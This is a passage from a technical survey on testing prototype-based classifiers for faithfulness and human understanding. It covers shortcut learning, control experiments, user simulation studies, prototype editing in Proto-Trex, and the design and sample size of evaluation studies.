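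In the other experiment, Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training images of 100 of the 200 species as low-quality JPEG files, which can happen without a deliberate attack when images come from different sources. Accuracy was 80 to 82 percent when the test images were compressed the same way, but 45 to 50 percent on the original test images, where similarities to the prototypes also dropped sharply. The networks had learned to rely on compression marks that people can hardly see, while their explanations showed matching parts of birds.

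Hoffmann and colleagues also tested remedies. Training on noisy images reduced the success rate of the first experiment to 34 and 27 percent, but accuracy on clean images fell by about 20 percentage points. Compressing random training images from all species worked better against the JPEG problem. Accuracy was then 75 to 78 percent on both test sets, and the similarities became more stable, though not completely. They describe their paper as a call for caution and do not reject prototypes.

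Later work mostly supports the criticism. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) shows a bird classifier that reaches 85 percent accuracy with prototypes taken from pictures of cars. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of such image classifiers, notes that a similarity score does not show whether color or shape made two patches similar. It suggests changing one property at a time and checking whether the prototype still matches. For text, a builder could keep the complaint about slow service and change only the food, or remove the "but" without changing the meaning.

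Other researchers have started to measure how well machine similarity matches human judgments of similarity. *ProtoSSL* (2026) argues that this has to be done for each model. In its study, seven final-year medical students judged whether prototypes of heart recordings were good examples of a diagnosis and convincing matches for new recordings. The models that classified better did not necessarily have the prototypes that the students preferred. *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead uses automatic measures of visual similarity, and calls them an imperfect substitute for human judgment. The closest equivalent for text is to use a separate sentence encoder to compare the input with the displayed training text, but the encoder may share some of the classifier's weaknesses.

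Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that their text classifier also relies on a black-box encoder and may give explanations that don't match human understanding. The JPEG experiment would be easy to adapt to text. Suppose most negative reviews come from a website that uses curly quotation marks and most positive ones from a website that uses straight ones. The encoder could separate the labels by punctuation while the prototypes displayed sensible complaints and compliments. If accuracy and similarities fell after converting all the quotation marks in the test texts, that would show the encoder was relying on punctuation.

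### Four controls

A score from any of these tests means little without a comparison in which the explanation should fail. The table lists four controls for prototype classifiers.

| Control | Procedure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | Replace the prototypes with random vectors, freeze them and retrain the head | Accuracy hardly falls |
| Shuffled projections | Exchange the displayed texts among prototypes of the same label | People find the shuffled explanations as convincing as the real ones |
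| Another random seed | Retrain with the same data and settings, and explain the same texts | The labels agree but the displayed texts have little in common |
| Paraphrase | Reword the input without changing its meaning | The label stays the same but the closest prototype changes |

A model with 1,000 prototypes will probably do badly on the first control, because a classification head that uses squared distances to that many random prototypes can already express almost any linear classifier. Good accuracy then doesn't show whether the learned prototypes are meaningful.

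The control has to shuffle explanations only among texts with the same label. Otherwise, a complaint could appear as the explanation for a positive label. Readers would notice the mismatch at once, and the control would only show that they can recognize sentiment.

Training with different seeds can give different explanations that are both faithful, because different prototypes can produce the same classifier. The displayed texts therefore describe one training run, and readers should not treat them as facts about the review.

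The paraphrase control needs its own baseline, as an invented example shows. A builder uses 100 reviews to test a classifier with 20 prototypes. Someone paraphrases each review, for example rewriting the soup review as "tasty soup, though we waited ages for it", and a second person confirms that the meaning is the same. The label stays the same for 96 reviews, and the closest prototype stays the same for 62.

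Whether 62 is a good result depends on how often the closest prototype would match anyway. The builder therefore pairs each review with a random other review that has the same predicted label. The closest prototype is the same in 40 of these 100 pairs, because a few prototypes serve most of the texts. The share of the possible improvement over this baseline is:

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.37$$

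The difference of 22 percentage points is about three standard errors, so the choice of prototype reflects more than the label. But for 38 of the 100 reviews, wording the same opinion differently would have changed the explanation.

The builder should read those 38 pairs. If both prototypes show complaints about waiting, they are near duplicates and the change is harmless. If one shows complaints about waiting and the other about cold food, the interface should display both with their contributions, or describe the match only as "similar to other negative reviews".

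## Testing whether people understand and can correct the model

An explanation can describe the computation accurately and still mislead readers about how the classifier behaves. Only studies with people can detect this. People's ratings of an explanation are the easiest thing to measure, but they are weak evidence of whether people understand the classifier.

### Ratings of explanations

Rajagopal and colleagues had 14 computer science graduate students compare SelfExplain with two post-hoc methods: influence functions and word highlights based on derivatives of the output. For each of 50 sentences from SST-2, the students saw the correct label, the predicted label and the explanations, in shuffled order and without the names of the methods. SelfExplain gained 32 percent on whether the explanation adequately justified the prediction, and 29 percent over the better of the other methods on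 understandability. It also had the highest average trust score.

These ratings measure plausibility. Even if the classifier relied on "but" in the soup review, a student would probably prefer an explanation that named "slow". The ratings are also relative, so SelfExplain could be rated highest even if its retrieved phrases contradicted the text, as long as people found the alternatives harder to read.

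Hase and Bansal tested whether people's ratings of explanations predict how well they understand the model. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well an explanation showed the reasons for a prediction, then predicted the model's label for an edited version of the text. In 640 responses on movie reviews, an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in participants' accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. A weak relationship is therefore possible, but this result does not justify using ratings as a substitute for a test of understanding.

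### Predicting the label of the explained text

Rajagopal and colleagues also ran a forward simulation, in which three judges predicted SelfExplain's labels for 16 sentences with and without explanations. The judges did 22 percent better on average with explanations. For each label, SelfExplain had classified half the sentences correctly and half incorrectly, so a judge who always gave the true sentiment would match it only half the time. That is good design, but three judges and 16 sentences give only 48 answers per condition. If the 22 percent means percentage points, the improvement is about 11 answers.

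A more basic problem is that the judges predicted the label of the same sentence that the explanation was about. An explanation that only stated the predicted label, such as "negative", would get a perfect score. SelfExplain's phrases can also reveal the label, because the model selects phrases that support it.

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test of proto-lm on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers per text tried to replicate the model's decisions on 50 sentences from SST-2 and 50 pairs from QNLI, where the task is to decide whether a sentence answers a question. The comparison included three post-hoc methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of the text, and the other two use gradients.

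| Explanation shown | SST-2, decisions replicated (percent) | QNLI, decisions replicated (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Random prototypes | 42.3 | 48.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 78.0 | 88.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 84.7 | 84.3 |
| LIME | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| proto-lm's closest prototypes | 90.0 | 92.0 |

People can easily judge sentiment without help, and the best proto-lm model labels 97.0 percent of SST-2 sentences correctly. Someone who ignored the explanations and judged 90 percent of the sentences correctly would therefore match about 88 percent of the model's decisions. The match rates for LIME and proto-lm are both within three points of that figure.

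This makes the 42.3 percent for random prototypes strange. It is lower than the 50 percent expected by chance, and far lower than people should get by reading the sentences. The published questionnaire may explain why. It shows five matched reviews, each with its label underneath. In the example with proto-lm's own matches, all five are positive, so a worker can answer without reading the review. A worker who relied only on the labels of random prototypes would do no better than chance.

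The example questionnaire for LIME and the gradient methods has a different flaw. Participants have to give the sentiment of the review instead of the model's decision, so the methods were not tested on the same task. Even if they had been, proto-lm's lead over LIME would be too small to mean much. With 150 answers per method and task, the lead is about four answers on SST-2 and two or three on QNLI.

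### Recognizing propaganda with PROTOTEX

Das and colleagues chose a task that people find hard, which makes it easier to see whether an explanation helps. Mechanical Turk workers judged whether news sentences contained propaganda, using definitions and examples of four types. The 20 sentences included five each of the model's true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. The researchers told participants that the model was wrong half the time, and collected 540 responses across this study and a second study on predicting the model's output.

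Without help, participants were right 59 percent of the time. With five random training sentences as the "explanation", they were right only 44 percent of the time. In the other two conditions they saw the training sentences for the five most influential prototypes, either alone or together with the model's prediction. Das and colleagues then selected subsets of the responses to imitate models of different accuracy:

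| Accuracy of the model | Participants correct with examples and prediction (percent) |
|---|---|
| Always wrong | 26 |
| Right 75 percent of the time | 67 |
| Always right | 84 |

With examples alone and a model that was always wrong, participants were right 38 percent of the time.

The 84 percent accuracy on sentences that the model labels correctly isn't directly comparable to the unaided 59 percent, because those sentences may also be easier for people. The fair baseline is unaided accuracy on the same sentences. The results also suggest that participants mostly followed the model whether or not it was right. When the model was right 75 percent of the time, participants achieved 67 percent, but copying every prediction would have given them 75 percent. At 50 percent model accuracy, they did worse than with no help.

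The study had no condition that showed the prediction alone, so it can't separate the effect of the examples from that of seeing the prediction. A helpful explanation should make people more likely to reject wrong predictions, but the study found no sign of this. Participants did worse on texts the model misclassified when they saw the prediction as well as the examples.

In the second study, participants saw either PROTOTEX's examples or random ones, then predicted the model's label. They were right 50 percent of the time with PROTOTEX's examples and 43.3 percent with random ones. The five possible answers included "I have no idea", so Das and colleagues set the random-guessing baseline at 40 percent.

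Most of this difference arises because participants answered more often when they saw PROTOTEX's examples. They could not make a prediction in 8 percent of cases with those examples and in 23.3 percent with random ones. When they did make a prediction, they were no more accurate with PROTOTEX's examples (about 54 percent right) than with random ones (about 56 percent). The sample is also small. The published percentages fit 60 responses per condition, which would make the gap between 50 and 43.3 percent only four responses.

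The design of the classifier may partly explain this result. PROTOTEX has one prototype for ordinary sentences and 19 for propaganda, so at least four of the five prototypes shown are always propaganda prototypes. The examples for a sentence the model classifies as ordinary can therefore look much like those for a sentence it flags as propaganda. An interface that also showed each prototype's contribution, with its sign, would make the difference visible.

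### Matching sentences and finding errors in ProtoryNet

Hong and colleagues surveyed 111 people about ProtoryNet, which gives every sentence its own prototype, and ProSeNet, which compares whole texts. Of the respondents, 42 were non-technical users from Mechanical Turk, and the others had at least a master's degree and knew how recurrent networks work.

In the first task, participants saw a text and chose the best-fitting prototype from four options: the model's own choice, two random prototypes and "none of the above". Over ten questions per model, they agreed with ProtoryNet's choice significantly more often than with ProSeNet's. Technical and non-technical users did about equally well, and both groups found the choice easier with ProtoryNet. The task tests whether the model matches texts to prototypes as people would, but not whether people can predict the label. The random prototypes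 are also weak alternatives, since they will often concern a different subject or express the opposite opinion.

The second task was closer to what a user might do in practice. Hong and colleagues taught each participant how one of the two models works, then showed them three wrong predictions and asked which prototype was a bad match. Participants generally did better with ProtoryNet, but the difference was not significant for non-technical users. The researchers decided the correct answers by discussion, and the participants' majority choices later agreed with them.

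The survey included only three errors per person, and all of them had a visible cause. ProtoryNet can also fail when every sentence has a sensible prototype but the LSTM combines the prototypes wrongly. Participants can't find such an error by reading prototypes, so the survey may overstate how much of the model's behavior people can diagnose.

### Hase and Bansal's simulation tests

Hase and Bansal designed their study to avoid most of these problems. They tested 32 undergraduates in person, all of whom had taken a course in computer science or statistics, and collected 2,166 responses. The models classified movie-review excerpts as positive or negative, or predicted from tabular data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

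One of the five types of explanation came from a prototype model. Its score for a label is the text's similarity to the closest prototype of that label:

$$f(x)_c = \max_{p_k \in P_c} \exp\!\left(-\lVert g(x) - p_k \rVert^2\right)$$

Here $g$ is the encoder and $P_c$ contains the 40 prototypes for label $c$. Only one prototype determines each score, so the explanation can be short. Participants saw that prototype's text, the score, and up to six words that mattered most for the similarity. The model classified 80.6 percent of the reviews correctly, compared with 80.9 percent for the same encoder with an ordinary head.

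In the forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, predicted its output for new texts, studied the same 16 examples again with explanations, and then made the predictions again. No explanations were given for the test texts, since these could have revealed the answers. In the counterfactual test, participants saw a text, its correct label and the model's prediction, and predicted the model's output for an edited version. They did this first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one. The model was right on half the texts, and half the edits changed its output.

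The table gives the percentage-point change in participants' accuracy after they saw explanations. The first two result columns and the last two split the same responses in different ways.

| | Text | Tabular data | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations (percent) | 62.7 | 70.7 | 69.7 | 63.1 |
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor, which finds words or values that nearly fix the prediction | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
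| Path of edits that changes the prediction | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Prototype model | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only LIME on tabular data and prototypes in the counterfactual test had statistically significant results. No method clearly helped on text. The 95 percent intervals extend 8 to 13 points in each direction, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

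The prototype result is encouraging but uncertain. It combines text with tabular data, and its p-value of 0.032 comes from a set of 20 comparisons, where chance alone would produce about one result below 0.05. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototype explanations may help only when people can see them next to the input. In the forward test, participants had to remember what they had learned from 16 examples, and some said this was difficult.

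Two of the edited reviews show when a prototype helps. The model labeled "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two" as positive. Its closest prototype was a review that called a film not great but perfectly acceptable, and the explanation highlighted "but" and "funny" as the important words. Both words remained after the edit, so a reader could infer that the label would stay positive. Five of six participants who saw either this explanation or LIME's predicted the label correctly, compared with three of six who saw no explanation.

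The second review praised "a bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". Its closest prototype was a review praising a different film's director, and the explanation named no important words, so readers could not use it to tell which edits would matter. No method improved their accuracy on this item. The edit was also odd, because a program had replaced words with their neighbors in an embedding space and produced "vibrant with devoid events".

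Researchers have since applied counterfactual simulation to large language models. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses it to compare attribution scores expressed in words with reasons the model writes itself. Such work does not show whether phrase scores or prototypes help people predict a dedicated classifier's outputs. For prototypes, Hase and Bansal's study is still the better guide, although it used a small recurrent network that is much weaker than a fine-tuned transformer.

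### Editing prototypes in Proto-Trex

People who can see why a classifier goes wrong may be able to correct it, but only if the explanation component helps determine the prediction. SelfExplain's phrase store does not affect predictions, so deleting a misleading phrase from it would improve the explanations shown without changing any label.

Friedrich and colleagues designed their prototype classifier, Proto-Trex, to be edited. Its prototype layer measures cosine similarity to ten prototypes, and its head has no bias term. Each prototype's importance is its similarity multiplied by its weight. In the version that works with whole texts, they replace each prototype's vector with the embedding of a training text, a step called projection, and then retrain the head. With SBERT as the encoder, projection lowered accuracy by about half a point on Yelp reviews but by ten points on toxic comments.

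In each round of interaction, the classifier labels a text and shows its most important prototypes. The user accepts them or asks for a change, in which case the model retrains the affected parts and shows a new explanation. Users can remove a prototype, add one or replace its text. If they dislike a prototype but have no replacement in mind, they can have the model learn a new one from a random start or adjust the existing one, while the prototypes they like stay fixed. Users can also shorten a prototype's text, as long as its embedding has a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to the original. Retraining the head after an edit sets the weights, so users do not set them themselves.

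In a model for Yelp reviews, Friedrich and colleagues tried these edits on a long, redundant complaint about customer service. For edits that needed new text, they suggested "They offer a bad service."

| Edit | Accuracy afterwards (percent) |
|---|---|
| None | 93.64 |
| Retrain the head only | 93.64 |
| Shorten the text | 93.64 |
| Remove the prototype | 93.61 |
| Replace its text | 93.78 |
| Add the new text and keep the old prototype | 93.79 |
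| Learn a new prototype from a random start | 93.80 |
| Adjust the existing prototype | 93.81 |

The largest gain is 0.17 points, about the same as the reported spread of 0.16 across runs of this model. The edits did no harm, but the table is not good evidence that they improved the classifier. It does show that a user can often replace a prototype with a more readable one without making the classifier worse, which makes sense because removing the prototype altogether lowers performance by only 0.03 points.

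Editing prototypes can also change explanations the user was not working on. For the review "I really like the good food and kind service here", the most important prototype was originally "Oliver Rocks! Great hidden gem", with a similarity of 0.52 and a weight of 8.07. A prototype praising delicious food and great service had a similarity of 0.84 but a weight of only 3.04. After Friedrich and colleagues shortened some of the prototypes, the second prototype's weight rose to 5.02, making it the most important, and the first dropped out of the top four. The new explanation is better, but a user who shortens a text would hardly expect this change.

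Proto-Trex also has a soft form of replacement, in which the user states a certainty $c$ between 0 and 1. Training then pulls the old prototype towards the suggested text only until their similarity reaches $c$. With a certainty of 0.5, the suggestion had no effect, because any two clearly negative prototypes were already more similar than that. With a certainty of 1, the prototype became the suggested text. The printed loss contains $\max(\cos(p_{\text{old}}, p_{\text{new}}), c)$, and minimizing this would push the two apart. A version that matches the description is:

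$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{edit}} = \lambda \max\big(0,\ c - \cos(p_{\text{old}}, p_{\text{new}})\big)$$

The researchers made all these edits themselves as demonstrations, without outside participants. The edits were meant to make an explanation more readable, not to correct a wrong label, so they don't show whether ordinary users can find the prototype behind an error and repair it.

ProSeNet, an earlier model by Ming, Xu, Qu and Ren, let domain experts revise its prototypes by hand. *ProtoSteer* (Ming, Xu and colleagues, 2019) turned this approach into a visual interface where people with little knowledge of machine learning can inspect, criticize and revise a sequence model's prototypes.

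### One edit to the soup classifier

The classifier in an earlier example had two prototypes, each with a weight of 2 for its own label. The negative prototype was "we waited two hours and the food was inedible" at (0.4, 3.0), and the positive one was "great food" at (1.6, 0.4). The similarity between a review at $v$ and a prototype at $p$ was $\exp(-\lVert v - p \rVert^2)$. The soup review at (0.4, 1.2) was too mild to resemble the negative prototype, so the classifier wrongly labeled it positive.

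A user notices this and replaces the furious complaint with "the service was slow", which the encoder places at (0.2, 1.6). The table follows three reviews through the edit. The second review, "great soup, slightly slow service", is at (1.0, 1.2) and should be positive. All the numbers are invented.

| Probability of "negative" | Before | Text replaced | Head retrained | Prototype added instead, head retrained |
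|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup review (negative) | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Great soup, slightly slow service (positive) | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.46 |
| Two-hour wait, inedible food (negative) | 0.88 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.91 |

Replacing the text takes effect without any training. The encoder calculates one new vector, every review gets a new similarity to it, and the soup review gets the right label. But the change also makes the classifier label the second review as negative, because it also mentions slow service. Retraining the head corrects this by raising the weight of "great food" from 2 to 3.

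The classifier is still barely more than 50% confident about the furious complaint, which used to match its prototype perfectly. Retraining the head in this way doesn't help because the review is far from both remaining prototypes. Keeping the furious complaint as a prototype and adding the mild one as a third solves the problem, so adding a prototype is safer than replacing one when the old prototype still represents some texts well.

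Editing the prototypes cannot change how the encoder represents a text. If the encoder places every review containing "but" near the complaints, the user has to retrain it, for example on additional positive reviews that contain "but". Editing a prototype's text affects predictions only if it also changes the prototype's vector. In a classifier that uses training texts only as labels for its prototypes, typing in a new text would change the explanation but not the predictions.

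### Designing a sound study

To test whether people understand a prototype classifier, a builder can combine the best parts of these studies. Each participant sees a review, the predicted label and, depending on the condition, an explanation. The participant then predicts which label the classifier will give an edited version of the review. A leaked label helps less with this question than with one about the original review.

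The study needs three groups. The first sees no explanation, which shows how well people do by reading alone. The second sees training texts from random prototypes with the predicted label, and the third sees the texts of the prototypes that contributed most. If the second and third groups do equally well, the classifier's choice of examples adds nothing. All three groups see the same predicted labels, so knowing the label for the original review gives no group an advantage.

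The classifier should be wrong on half the original reviews, and half the edits should change its output. Participants should know both facts and have to answer every question, so that willingness to guess is not mistaken for understanding. People should write the edits, because programs that substitute words produce sentences that nobody would write. For the soup review, the edits could change "slow" to "quick", swap the two halves, or replace "but" with "and". The last edit would show whether participants had noticed that the classifier relies on "but".

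The number of answers needed in each condition depends on the accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ that the study should be able to tell apart. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, it is:

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Detecting an improvement from 60 to 70 percent takes about 350 independent answers per condition. Answers from the same person tend to be similar, so more are needed in practice. If each person answers 16 questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.05, the study needs about 620 answers, or 39 people, per condition. It should also use many different reviews, since a result based on 16 texts may not hold for others.

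A cheap pilot study can use a small trained model in place of human participants. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) did this for Hase and Bansal's forward test. With 16 training examples, the simulated participant reached 94.2 percent accuracy with LIME, 89.2 percent with Anchor and 82.3 percent without explanations. The human results, which match those for tabular data, were 81.9, 75.8 and 70.7 percent. The order was the same, but the simulated participant was much more accurate. A pilot can therefore rule out explanations that contain no useful information, but it can't predict how much people will learn from the rest.

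Testing whether people can correct the model requires a separate experiment. Participants see a set of the classifier's errors and have a fixed time, perhaps 30 minutes, to edit its prototypes. The builder then measures accuracy on new texts of the kind that caused the errors, and separately on all other texts, because an edit that fixes some errors can cause others. A second group of participants should spend the same amount of time labeling additional training texts. If the labels correct more errors than the edits do, labeling is the better use of people's time.
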